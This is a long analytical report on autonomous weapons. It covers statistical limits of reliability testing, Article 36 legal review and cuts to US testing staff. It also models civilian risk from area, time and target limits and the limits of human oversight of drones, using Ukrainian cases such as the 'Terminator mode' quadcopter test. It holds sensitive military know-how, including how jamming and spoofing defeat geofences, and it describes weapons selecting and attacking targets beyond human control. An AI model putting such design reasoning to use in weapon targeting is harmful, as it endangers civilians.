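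Passing a small test is weak evidence of reliability. A weapon that fails once in 100 trials on average still has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. Larger tests can also fail weapons that meet the standard. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is well within the 1-in-1,000 standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000 the chance rises to 74%, so developers who want to be fairly sure of demonstrating a given failure rate need a weapon that fails about a tenth as often.

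The meaning of a failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per vehicle allows many more failures than 1 in 1,000 per flight, because a single flight may pass over hundreds of vehicles.

Detectors need more testing than soldiers. Armies do not put soldiers through 3,000 trials before sending them to the front, but they have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and two soldiers looking at the same odd lorry may reach different conclusions. Every copy of a detector makes the same mistake when given the same image, so if an army buys 10,000 drones with a flawed detector, all of them will have the flaw.

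Mathematical proof can replace trials for some properties. The Department of Defense recommends such proofs, known as "formal methods," as a supplement to physical tests. Engineers might prove, for example, that the software never releases a weapon when the navigation system reports a position outside the permitted area. They cannot prove that the detector never mistakes a tractor for a tank, because nobody can write a formula for what a tractor looks like.

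### Why a battlefield breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule needs trials that are independent and representative, and weapon tests often fall short on both counts.

First, the trials may not be independent. Suppose testers use 3,000 pictures of only 30 lorries, 100 of each. If the detector gets one picture of a lorry right, it will probably get the next one right too. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per lorry and ρ is the correlation between results for the same lorry. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. Even if the detector gets every picture right, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

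Representative trials are even harder to obtain. An upper bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 30 of 3,000 clean trials took place in snow, the overall bound is 1 in 1,000, but the bound for snow is about 1 in 10. An army fighting through a snowy winter would in effect be relying on a weapon tested only 30 times. Even with only five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, by day and by night, there are 40 combinations, so 3,000 clean trials in each would require 120,000 trials. The Department of Defense accepts that test points may have to be "denser and wider" than its usual statistical designs provide.

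More trials do not show how a weapon will perform in conditions that nobody foresaw. Distribution shift affects test data as well as training data, because testers usually collect data in the same places and seasons as developers. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be correct for the test range, but a commander can infer little from it about how the weapon will perform against an enemy who has started to weld cages onto tanks or park them among farm machinery.

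Testing is still worth doing because it can show that a weapon fails too often, and a few dozen trials are often enough. If a detector attacks 1 in 20 civilian vehicles, 100 trials with such vehicles will almost certainly reveal the problem. Testing can seldom establish that a weapon's failure rate will be very low wherever it is used.

### Updates after fielding

Retraining changes the numbers inside the network and can alter decisions unrelated to the reason for retraining. A model retrained to recognize targets under a new kind of camouflage may also become more likely to classify any cluttered shape as a tank. The 3,000 clean trials tested the old model, so they don't show that the retrained one is equally reliable.

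The Department of Defense advises that a changed model and its data may have to be verified again, and that the model may need new certification under the US directive on autonomous weapons. Test teams and facilities that a normal programme would shut down after fielding have to be kept. They are needed even if the software stays the same, because performance can drift as the surroundings change.

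Testers can sometimes reuse the evidence from an old model by running it and the new one on the same recorded images and counting the decisions that differ. If none differ in 30,000 independent and representative recordings, the 3/n rule puts the rate of disagreement below 1 in 10,000. The new model's failure rate can then exceed the old one's by no more than that, and most of the earlier evidence carries over. In practice some decisions will differ, because updates are meant to change them, and people will have to review the differences to see which are improvements. This comparison is far cheaper than new field trials, but it works only if the army has kept its recordings and they resemble the present war.

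### Legal review under Article 36

After testers measure how a weapon behaves, lawyers have to decide whether an army may use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. Some states proposed an international body for this during the drafting of the 1977 protocol, but the idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

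Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, but they review weapons as a matter of national policy. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) argues that the duty to review weapons has a second basis in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. A state that fields a weapon without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This reading would also cover weapons that change after fielding, which are harder to fit within the wording of Article 36.

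An Article 36 review of a poison or a blinding laser can largely concentrate on the weapon itself, but a review of an AI-enabled autonomous weapon also has to consider its training data, its updates and how it will be used. The weapon's behaviour comes from its training data, which may contain gaps or examples that an enemy has tampered with, and tests under normal conditions might not reveal the tampering. Each update also changes its behaviour, and Article 36 does not state how large a change makes a weapon "new". The same software may be lawful against tanks in a desert and unlawful against lorries near a town.

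Goussac and Liivoja conclude that a review should identify the conditions in which a weapon is lawful, rather than simply pass or fail it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, similarly argues that reviews can inform commanders how to use such technology lawfully. This approach is sensible, and it would make approval much narrower than people tend to assume. Approval would cover one version of the software, used against certain targets in certain surroundings, and would lapse when any of these changed. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when a learning system should trigger a new review. A cautious rule would reopen the review whenever retraining alters targeting decisions in the comparison tests described above.

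Reviewers also depend on manufacturers, who hold much of the performance data and may withhold it as a trade secret. States could require access in the purchase contract. Outsiders have even less information, because there is no international inspection of military AI and states rarely publish reviews. Goussac and Liivoja regard openness about the review procedure, if not the results, as one of the few ways for states to reassure each other. Even a perfect review only applies existing law, so it can't settle how much human involvement the law should require.

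### Who is left to test

The most detailed recent figures on testing capacity come from the United States and show a large reduction. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for the U.S. Congress, examined DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut civilian staff. According to GAO, the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 in January 2026. Those in the land warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and then rose to 5. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting point of 126 positions, 106 of them filled.

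The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Staff have an interest in defending their office, but GAO also concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight.

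Hegseth argued that much of the work was redundant and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. GAO did find that some processes had become simpler. The armed services run most tests themselves, so having fewer overseers need not mean fewer tests, but it does leave fewer people outside the programme who can challenge its results. None of these figures is specific to AI, but the shortage of AI expertise began before the cuts. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. A year later DOT&E still listed skills in software integration and data analytics among the things it needed to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems.

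The Pentagon has agreed with GAO that the department's test policies also need revision, and it plans to finish revising them by the end of 2026.

### Speed in Ukraine and in peacetime

Ukraine develops weapons while under attack, and designs there can change within weeks as each side adapts to the other's jamming and camouflage. Suppose a developer releases a new targeting model every four weeks and has to show from scratch each time that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. That would take 107 independent trials every day without a failure. Few developers could run that many, so much of the testing happens at the front.

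A few uses in combat can prove little about how reliably an autonomous weapon selects targets. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier with ten autonomous quadcopters. According to the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, operators who later flew other drones over the area found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Even if none of the ten had engaged a wrong target, the true rate of false engagement could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

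Front-line feedback also reveals missed targets more reliably than civilian harm. A unit soon notices when its drones miss tanks, because the tanks keep coming, but it may never learn that a drone out of contact hit a civilian van ten kilometres behind enemy lines. A strike cannot be counted as error-free if nobody has checked its result. Rapid wartime development is therefore likely to improve weapons' ability to hit targets sooner than their ability to spare civilians.

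Peacetime acquisition, by contrast, tends to be slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and programme officials have told GAO that problems discovered in testing contribute to delays. The testing system is to blame when a programme waits a year for a free test range. But when a programme spends that year repairing a fault that a test uncovered, the fault caused the delay, and soldiers would have found it later if the test had not.

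The American leadership has nevertheless prioritized speed. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. That target concerns general-purpose models, not the detector in a missile, but 30 days leaves little time to test any used to plan attacks. In a speech that month, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

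There is a strong argument for fielding weapons quickly. Soldiers and civilians die while a useful weapon is still being tested, and the people who run the tests don't have to answer for those deaths. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and, with AI assistance, achieve success rates as high as 95%. Months of extra trials would have let more attack drones reach Ukrainian cities, and an interceptor that targets other drones has few opportunities to mistake a civilian for its target.

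The argument is much weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles. Suppose either weapon would save 20 lives a month, so a three-month delay for testing would lose 60. If testing the interceptor had a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, it would save 10 lives on average, too few to justify the delay. If the chance were 50% for the vehicle hunter, testing would save 100 lives on average, enough to justify it. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but whether testing justifies a delay clearly depends on the weapon, and a general instruction to go faster doesn't account for that.

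Delaying a weapon to run 3,000 trials is also likely to do less harm in peacetime than in war. Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Hegseth asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but in peacetime a month of testing leads to more deaths only if fighting starts before the weapon is ready. That could happen, but an untested weapon might not help much.

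A country already at war can still introduce a new weapon in stages. It can use the weapon first where there are hardly any civilians, send a second drone to film each strike, and allow wider use as it checks more strikes.

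## Limits on area, time and targets

Deployment limits restrict where a weapon may attack, for how long, against what and how many times. At best, a commander can learn from testing how often a weapon wrongly attacks the civilian vehicles it encounters. The commander then decides how many it will encounter. Even if the error rate is tolerable, sending the weapon somewhere crowded, or leaving it there all day, can make it almost certain to hit a civilian vehicle.

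Unbounded deployment is the release of an autonomous weapon without effective limits on area, time or targets. It is a matter of degree, since any weapon eventually runs out of power. As the limits loosen, the weapon encounters more people and objects that it should not attack, and the information that justified the launch gets older.

### A simple exposure model

The expected number of false engagements on a mission is

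E = N × f × s

where N is the number of non-targets the weapon meets, f the chance that it wrongly attacks each one if nobody intervenes, and s the chance that nobody stops the attack.

Suppose a drone sweeps 6 square kilometres, wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets, and has no supervisor, so s = 1. Over farmland with 0.1 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it meets 0.6 of them on average, so E is 0.006, or about one false engagement in 170 missions. Over a town with 50 per square kilometre, it meets 300, so E is 3. The chance of at least one false engagement there is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

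A one-way drone destroys itself in its first attack, so it cannot make three false engagements. The relevant figure for such a drone is the 95%, while the expected value of 3 applies to a weapon that carries enough munitions to keep attacking.

| Civilian vehicles per km² | Area swept (km²) | Error per vehicle | Chance nobody stops it | Vehicles met | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
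| 0.1 | 6 | 1% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 1% | 100% | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50 | 6 | 1% | 100% | 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1% | 100% | 25 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 50 | 6 | 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50 | 6 | 1% | 10% | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |

Because the model multiplies its terms, a tenfold improvement in the detector reduces wrong attacks as much as an operator who stops nine in ten of them. Neither would make the town nearly as safe as the farmland. For that, the operator would have to stop 499 of every 500 wrong attacks, or the detector would have to make only one mistake per 50,000 civilian vehicles. Keeping the weapon out of the town achieves the same reduction without any engineering, but this doesn't help an army that has to fight an enemy there.

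Small risks also add up over many missions. A thousand sweeps of the farmland would produce six false engagements on average. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within a few years.

### What the model assumes

The 95% figure depends on errors being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from one model of lorry that the detector always mistakes for a target. That model makes up a fifth of the vehicles in one district out of twenty and is absent from the rest. A one-way drone sent to a random district then has about a 5% chance of a false engagement instead of 95%, but in the district with the lorries a false engagement is almost certain. The commander could not learn about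 this error from missions in the other nineteen districts.

The model also assumes that the drone finds no real target first. If three tanks are among the 300 civilian vehicles, and the drone recognises each tank 95% of the time, the chance that its single attack hits a civilian vehicle falls from 95% to about 47%.

Finally, the 1% has to be the total risk over the whole encounter with a vehicle. A drone that circles may see the same parked car twenty times, from different angles and in different light. If each look carried an independent 1% risk, the drone would have about an 18% chance of attacking that car.

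### Information that goes stale

A commander who launches a weapon at an enemy column usually knows where the column was a short while ago. If the column can travel at speed v, then after time t it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 30 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes and about 2,800 after an hour. Roads and terrain rule out much of that area, but the area to be searched still grows roughly with the square of the delay. A weapon that has to find the column an hour later therefore encounters far more civilian vehicles and is less likely to find the column.

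Civilians also move, so a road that was empty during a morning bombardment may fill with families at the first lull. A pilot watching by video can call off an attack there, but an autonomous weapon that is out of contact will go ahead with it.

Some information lasts longer. A bridge will be in the same place next week, although the people on it will be different.

### The limits one by one

An army can build a limit into the weapon's hardware or software, or order its soldiers to observe one. A built-in limit still works when a tired crew forgets its orders, but its reliability depends on the weapon's sensors and code. Commanders giving an order can take account of things that no sensor measures, such as a rumour that refugees are on the move, but soldiers may ignore the order.

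#### Target type

Engineers restrict the target type by choosing what the weapon senses and which classes its detector recognises, and a commander may then select from those classes. This can be the strongest limit because it can remove whole categories of objects from risk. For example, the Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on radar signals, so it cannot mistake a parked car for a tank.

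Limiting a weapon to a chosen type of target fails when civilian objects resemble that type, and it gives civilians no protection when the type is itself civilian. A drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and Ukrainian investigators believe Russia had trained it to recognise propane tanks, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

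Weapons that rank objects need an additional restriction, a minimum score below which they attack nothing. Without one, a weapon searching an empty field could attack a tractor because it was the highest-ranked object there. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in Sweden in which a small BAE Systems drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the parameters, and a pilot stood by on a working link but never intervened. The demonstration shows that a small aircraft can choose a target within limits that people set, but it provides no evidence that those limits would protect civilians, because there were none on the closed range.

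#### Area

The usual built-in area limit is a geofence, a boundary on a stored map. The weapon's software compares the weapon's position with this boundary and blocks attacks outside it. A commander can partly achieve the same effect by ordering crews to launch only from certain places and in certain directions. Both methods limit how many civilians the weapon can reach and can keep it out of a particular town.

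A geofence depends on an accurate reading of the weapon's position. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or broadcast false signals (spoofing). A drone whose calculated position is two kilometres off will apply the fence to the wrong piece of ground, even though its software is working as designed. A mathematical proof that the software obeys the fence does not cover this failure, because the proof assumes the reported position is correct.

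Cameras offer a partial remedy because they let a weapon navigate without satellite signals. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, explains that a drone or missile can find its position by matching the ground below to stored images, as American Tomahawk missiles could in the 1980s. But snow, smoke and shelling can make the ground look different from the stored images, so designers still have to decide what the weapon does when its position is uncertain. Holding fire is the safe choice, but it would let the enemy disable the weapon with a jammer, which is the problem autonomy was supposed to solve.

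The same investigation cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. The area limit matters more for such long-range weapons because a navigation or programming error can put many more towns within reach.

#### Duration

A timer can end the search after a set number of minutes, and a small battery also limits its length, even if nobody intended that. In a shorter search, the information used at launch has less time to go out of date, and fewer people can enter the area. The number of people entering matters even if the weapon stays in one place. If a drone watches a road used by 40 civilian vehicles an hour, 20 will pass in half an hour and 320 in eight hours. With no supervision and a 1% chance of mistakenly attacking each vehicle, the chance of at least one mistaken attack rises from 18% over half an hour to 96% over eight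 hours, although the watched area is the same.

An autonomous weapon's time limit usually runs from launch or arrival, but information about the target starts to age at the last sighting. A twenty-minute limit does little good if the sighting was already six hours old when the timer started. A better rule would count from the sighting and set a different limit for each kind of target, with minutes for a moving column and perhaps days for a fixed radar site.

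#### Self-deactivation

A weapon may still be dangerous after its time limit expires. Designers can make it fly home, destroy itself or disarm, for example by using a fuse that cannot fire once its battery is flat. Without such a mechanism, a time limit may end the search but leave live explosives in a field.

Some land mines are already built to meet legal time limits. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet this standard, 1,000 may remain after 30 days and 10 may still work after 120. The risk is much lower than with mines that last for decades, but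 the mines can still kill or injure people who walk through the field during the first month.

Drones fail too, and Tu.no reports that Ukrainian analysts recovered computer chips from Russian drones that did not explode when they hit the ground. Self-destructing above a street can also cause harm, so a weapon may need to select where to end its flight, which again requires it to determine its location.

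#### Number of attacks

A limit on the number of attacks can be physical, as with a drone that has one warhead, or set by a software counter in a weapon that carries several. It caps the harm from one fault but does not prevent the first wrong attack. In the town from the exposure model, with no real targets present, a weapon with one munition makes 0.95 false engagements on average, and a weapon with four makes about 2.7.

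The cap applies to each weapon, so an army can undo its effect by launching more of them. Ten one-way drones that separately sweep the same town would make about 9.5 wrong attacks in total, on average. A useful limit would therefore cover the whole operation and ideally make the weapons wait after the first strike until somebody has checked the result.

The strictest limit allows one attack on one object that a person has picked. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Ukraine tested such an interceptor in Kharkiv region. The operator clicks on an incoming Russian attack drone, and the interceptor flies to it, using AI to recognise and follow the target on the final approach. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the system automated 95% of the engagement. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target, but it is meant to deal with fast attackers, some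 of which fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. So the need for speed is not always a reason to let a weapon look for its own targets.

#### Presence of civilians

Commanders can restrict a weapon to places without civilians, or try to create such places with evacuations, warnings, curfews or fences. Designers can add a detector that blocks an attack when it finds people nearby who are not targets. If the area really has no civilians, the detector's mistakes cannot hurt any.

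Even a commander who can switch off a weapon can't control where other people go. Some residents stay in front-line towns because they are old, ill or unwilling to leave their animals, and others come back for belongings. After an evacuation order, soldiers may be tempted to treat everyone who remains as an enemy, although the law protects those civilians as much as before. The weapon's built-in check for people can also fail, because detectors can miss someone without any sign that they have done so, especially at night.

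The other five limits depend heavily on this one. An area limit protects civilians only if the chosen area has few of them in it, and a short time limit helps only if few are likely to arrive before it ends.

### A ship group at sea and a populated district

A weapon can search a much larger area without a higher risk of false engagements if non-targets are sparse there. Suppose a warship's crew locates a group of enemy ships and immediately fires a missile that takes 15 minutes to arrive. At 30 knots, the ships could move about 14 kilometres in that time, so the missile may have to search about 600 square kilometres, a hundred times the area that the drone sweeps in the exposure model. If there is one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the missile meets 0.6 of them on average, the same number of non-targets as the drone meets over farmland. With the same error rate of 1%, the expected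 number of false engagements is again 0.006.

The missile has other advantages. Its crew has chosen a particular group of ships, so the American directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous. Designers can base its target profile on the group's formation and radar signals as well as the shape of a ship. If the missile finds no match, it can fall into the sea.

When a drone is released over a populated district to find "military vehicles", nobody has identified a particular target, hundreds of other vehicles are nearby, and even a crash can kill someone. If a commander limited the search to a tenth of the area in the town example, the drone would still encounter 30 civilian vehicles, with a 26% chance of at least one false engagement.

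The missile can also lose its advantage without any change to its hardware or software. In a strait with fifty times as much merchant traffic, it would also meet 30 non-targets and have the same 26% chance of attacking one. If the sighting was an hour old at launch, the circle would grow to about 15,000 square kilometres and contain 15 merchant ships even in open water. A missile able to search all of it would have a 14% chance of attacking one of them, unless it found the enemy first.

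### The test near Bakhmut

The clearest reported case of a weapon with almost no limit on target type is the Ukrainian test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which disclosed the test on 10 June 2026, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies as chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center.

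According to Kokhanovskyy, the quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then activated what he called a "Terminator mode", in which the onboard AI searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video, so nobody could see what they were attacking or call them off. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

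The mission was therefore limited almost entirely by area, although the batteries also set some limit on duration, and the number of drones and munitions capped the number of attacks. If a weapon attacks everything it detects, its chance of wrongly attacking a civilian rises from 1% to its chance of detecting that civilian, which could be close to 100%. In the exposure model, expected false engagements on the farmland would then rise from 0.006 to nearly 0.6. Such a mission is safe for civilians only if there are none in the area, and even then wounded or surrendering soldiers have no protection.

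#### How far to believe the account

Kokhanovskyy described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and as a drone maker he had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. Ukrainian military officials did not respond to questions about the test. But two soldiers and a truck is a modest result for ten drones, and someone inventing a story to sell drones would probably have claimed more.

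The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Either the date is wrong or "counteroffensive" refers to a smaller local action.

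But an earlier Euromaidan Press article, *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, concluded from more than a dozen interviews that weapons able to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot did not yet exist. This suggests that such drones were not in common use. It does not refute Kokhanovskyy, because the people interviewed might not have known about a secret trial, and a single trial is not the same as regular service.

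The deaths are inferred from the later flight. Video from that flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not necessarily what had hit them, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that part of the front. It could not show whether the soldiers had been trying to surrender. The reported results also don't account for all ten drones. Some may have found nothing, crashed, or struck something the pilots never saw. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful and easy to deny that it happened.

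Official policy does not settle the matter either. Ukrainian officials say that people make the final decision to attack, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, although officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the ban was already in force in 2024, the test broke it, which would give the Ukrainian government a reason not to confirm the test. One academic concluded that the test must have shown that drones work better with humans in the loop. That would explain why Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the test, but so would the ban or a shortage of places where attacking everything was acceptable.

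The test plausibly took place roughly as described. There is too little evidence to say how well the drones chose their targets, and they had almost no choices to make.

### Ukraine's new drones in Crimea

Ukraine's largest recent trial of new long-range weapons has been its 2026 campaign against Russian forces in occupied Crimea. In *Нові реактивні дрони ЗСУ перетворили Крим на полігон*, Коваль describes the peninsula as a proving ground for new jet drones and names Peklo and Palianytsia among the weapons Ukraine uses there.

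Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, described the campaign to the Associated Press (Arhirova, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*). The drones have struck rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure, and Brovdi says his forces also destroyed more than 300 air-defence assets over several months to open a path for them. Wherever the Starlink satellite network reaches, he says, his forces need an average of three drones to destroy even the most heavily defended target. Planners choose different munitions for a bridge pier, a fuel truck and a moving train. Brovdi does not mention drones that select their own targets, so his account is evidence of new drones and tactics rather than of autonomous weapons.

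The campaign shows that a list of known targets can reduce some risks but not all of them. A bridge pier has a fixed position, so a weapon aimed at it needs no search, and the information about it hardly goes out of date. However, striking a lawful target can still affect civilians. Although Brovdi says that his forces avoid civilian infrastructure, their strikes on the grid have also cut off civilians' electricity. He justifies the strikes by the grid's role in powering Russian air defences, and has publicly apologised twice for the civilian power cuts.

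Limits of this kind are harder to apply to moving targets. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes trials of modules that steer drones automatically towards moving ground targets. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year and that a person still decides on each strike.

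Brovdi expects Russian jamming to degrade Starlink over Crimea to some degree. A drone that lost its connection on the way to a bridge could still find the bridge, but one sent to attack fuel trucks would have to select a truck without human input or abandon the attack.

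## When nobody can watch or stop the weapon

A commander sets deployment limits before launch, using the information available then. A person who watches the weapon in flight can respond to what has changed since, such as a bus that has pulled up beside the target. In the exposure model, this ability determines s, the chance that nobody stops a wrong attack. Reducing s is hard with a fast weapon and impossible with one that is out of contact.

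### What oversight needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An overseer can intervene only if they can tell that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. For a weapon in flight, the overseer needs a working link, useful information, enough time and the authority to abort.

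The link has to work in both directions, because an operator who receives the drone's video still cannot stop an attack if the abort command doesn't reach the drone. The operator also needs enough information to check whether the software has identified the target correctly. A box labelled "tank, 0.93" over a blurred patch of road shows how the software classified the object, but doesn't give the operator a way to check it. An operator with a working abort button may still lack the authority to use it, for instance if they need permission from a headquarters or expect to be punished for letting a tank escape.

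Oversight fails if any one of these four conditions is missing. If each is present in 90% of attacks, independently of the others, all four are present in only about 66% of attacks (0.9⁴).

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which also makes it harder to assign blame afterward. Wood and Rebera similarly point out that a person "in" or "on" the loop may not be able to intervene when it matters.

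Some oversight can take place after the attack. Developers can study many missions and retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. They can do this without a live link, but they need a record of what happened, and a drone that sends no video and destroys itself on impact leaves them very little to study.

### Eleven seconds

Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h, or about 27.8 metres per second, and recognises a target 300 metres ahead. It will arrive in

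300 / 27.8 ≈ 10.8 seconds.

The operator gets only part of that time. Suppose the video takes half a second to arrive, and the operator needs 2 seconds to turn to the right screen, 4 to examine the object and 1 to decide and press the button. The command takes another half second to reach the drone, which then needs 1.5 seconds, or about 40 metres, to veer away. That adds up to 9.5 seconds, leaving little more than a second to spare. These figures are assumptions. A trained operator might be faster, but a poor picture could easily cancel out the time saved.

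If a second drone raises an alert at the same moment, the operator finishes with the first after about 7.5 seconds and would not finish checking the second until 14.5 seconds, by which time the second drone has hit its target.

The table extends this to one operator who supervises several drones. Each drone raises an alert every two minutes on average, at random times, and each alert takes the operator 7 seconds to check. An alert that arrives while the operator is busy goes unchecked. The last column assumes the operator recognises and stops 90% of the wrong attacks he or she checks.

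| Drones per operator | Alerts per minute | Alerts nobody checks | Wrong attacks nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 43% |
| 20 | 10 | 54% | 58% |

With ten drones, the operator is busy only about a third of the time, yet fails to stop 43% of wrong attacks. Real alerts also cluster, so ten drones that reach the same village together may all raise alerts within a few seconds, when the operator can check only one or two. Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgement as a finite resource, which describes this operator's problem well.

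Designers can give the operator more time. A drone that recognises its target at 1 kilometre gives the operator 36 seconds, and one that circles before attacking can give minutes, though the enemy may shoot it down while it waits. Designers can also choose what the drone does when nobody checks an alert. If it attacks unless the operator objects, an unchecked mistake can kill someone. Requiring the operator's approval prevents this, but the army loses a target when an alert goes unchecked. A person then selects every target, so the weapon is no longer autonomous.

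Another proposal is to have a second machine supervise the first, since a machine would not get tired or distracted. Wood and Rebera accept this in some cases, though not as a full replacement for human judgement. But a supervising program that uses the same camera and similar training images is likely to make the same mistakes as the detector it supervises.

### When jamming cuts the link

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. It can return, crash, continue towards its last target or search for a new one, and each choice endangers different people.

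Returning to base is usually the safest choice for civilians near the target. But a returning drone brings a live warhead back to its own side and may lead the enemy to the crew. A small one-way drone may not have enough battery to fly back, and if the jamming has also disrupted satellite navigation, it may not find its way.

Crashing or landing stops the attack, but not always safely. The drone may come down on a house, or lie unexploded in a field where somebody could pick it up. The enemy can also recover the drone and study it.

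A drone that keeps to its last target after losing its link carries out a choice a person has already made. The risk depends on how far the drone is from the target when the link fails. It flies unsupervised for 11 seconds if the link fails 300 metres away, but for three minutes if it fails 5 kilometres away. In three minutes, the lorry it is following may join a queue of similar lorries, and the tracking software may switch to the wrong one. If the target is a tank, the crew may climb out and surrender.

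A drone that searches for a new target when it loses contact with its operator becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The number of civilian vehicles it encounters then depends on where it lost contact. The enemy partly determines that location, because its jamming can trigger the search over a village without anyone on either side intending it.

A sensible design would combine these responses. For example, a drone could finish its attack if the link fails in the last few hundred metres, but fly to an empty field and disarm itself if the link fails earlier.

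#### Why jamming favours autonomy

Jamming makes autonomy attractive even to a cautious army. As a hypothetical example, suppose jamming cuts the link to 80 of every 100 piloted drones before they strike. Software that can finish half of the interrupted attacks would raise the number of completed attacks from 20 to 60. Charter 97's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times report from January 2026, describes Ukrainian units adopting drones that resist jamming and complete the final stage of an attack without an operator.

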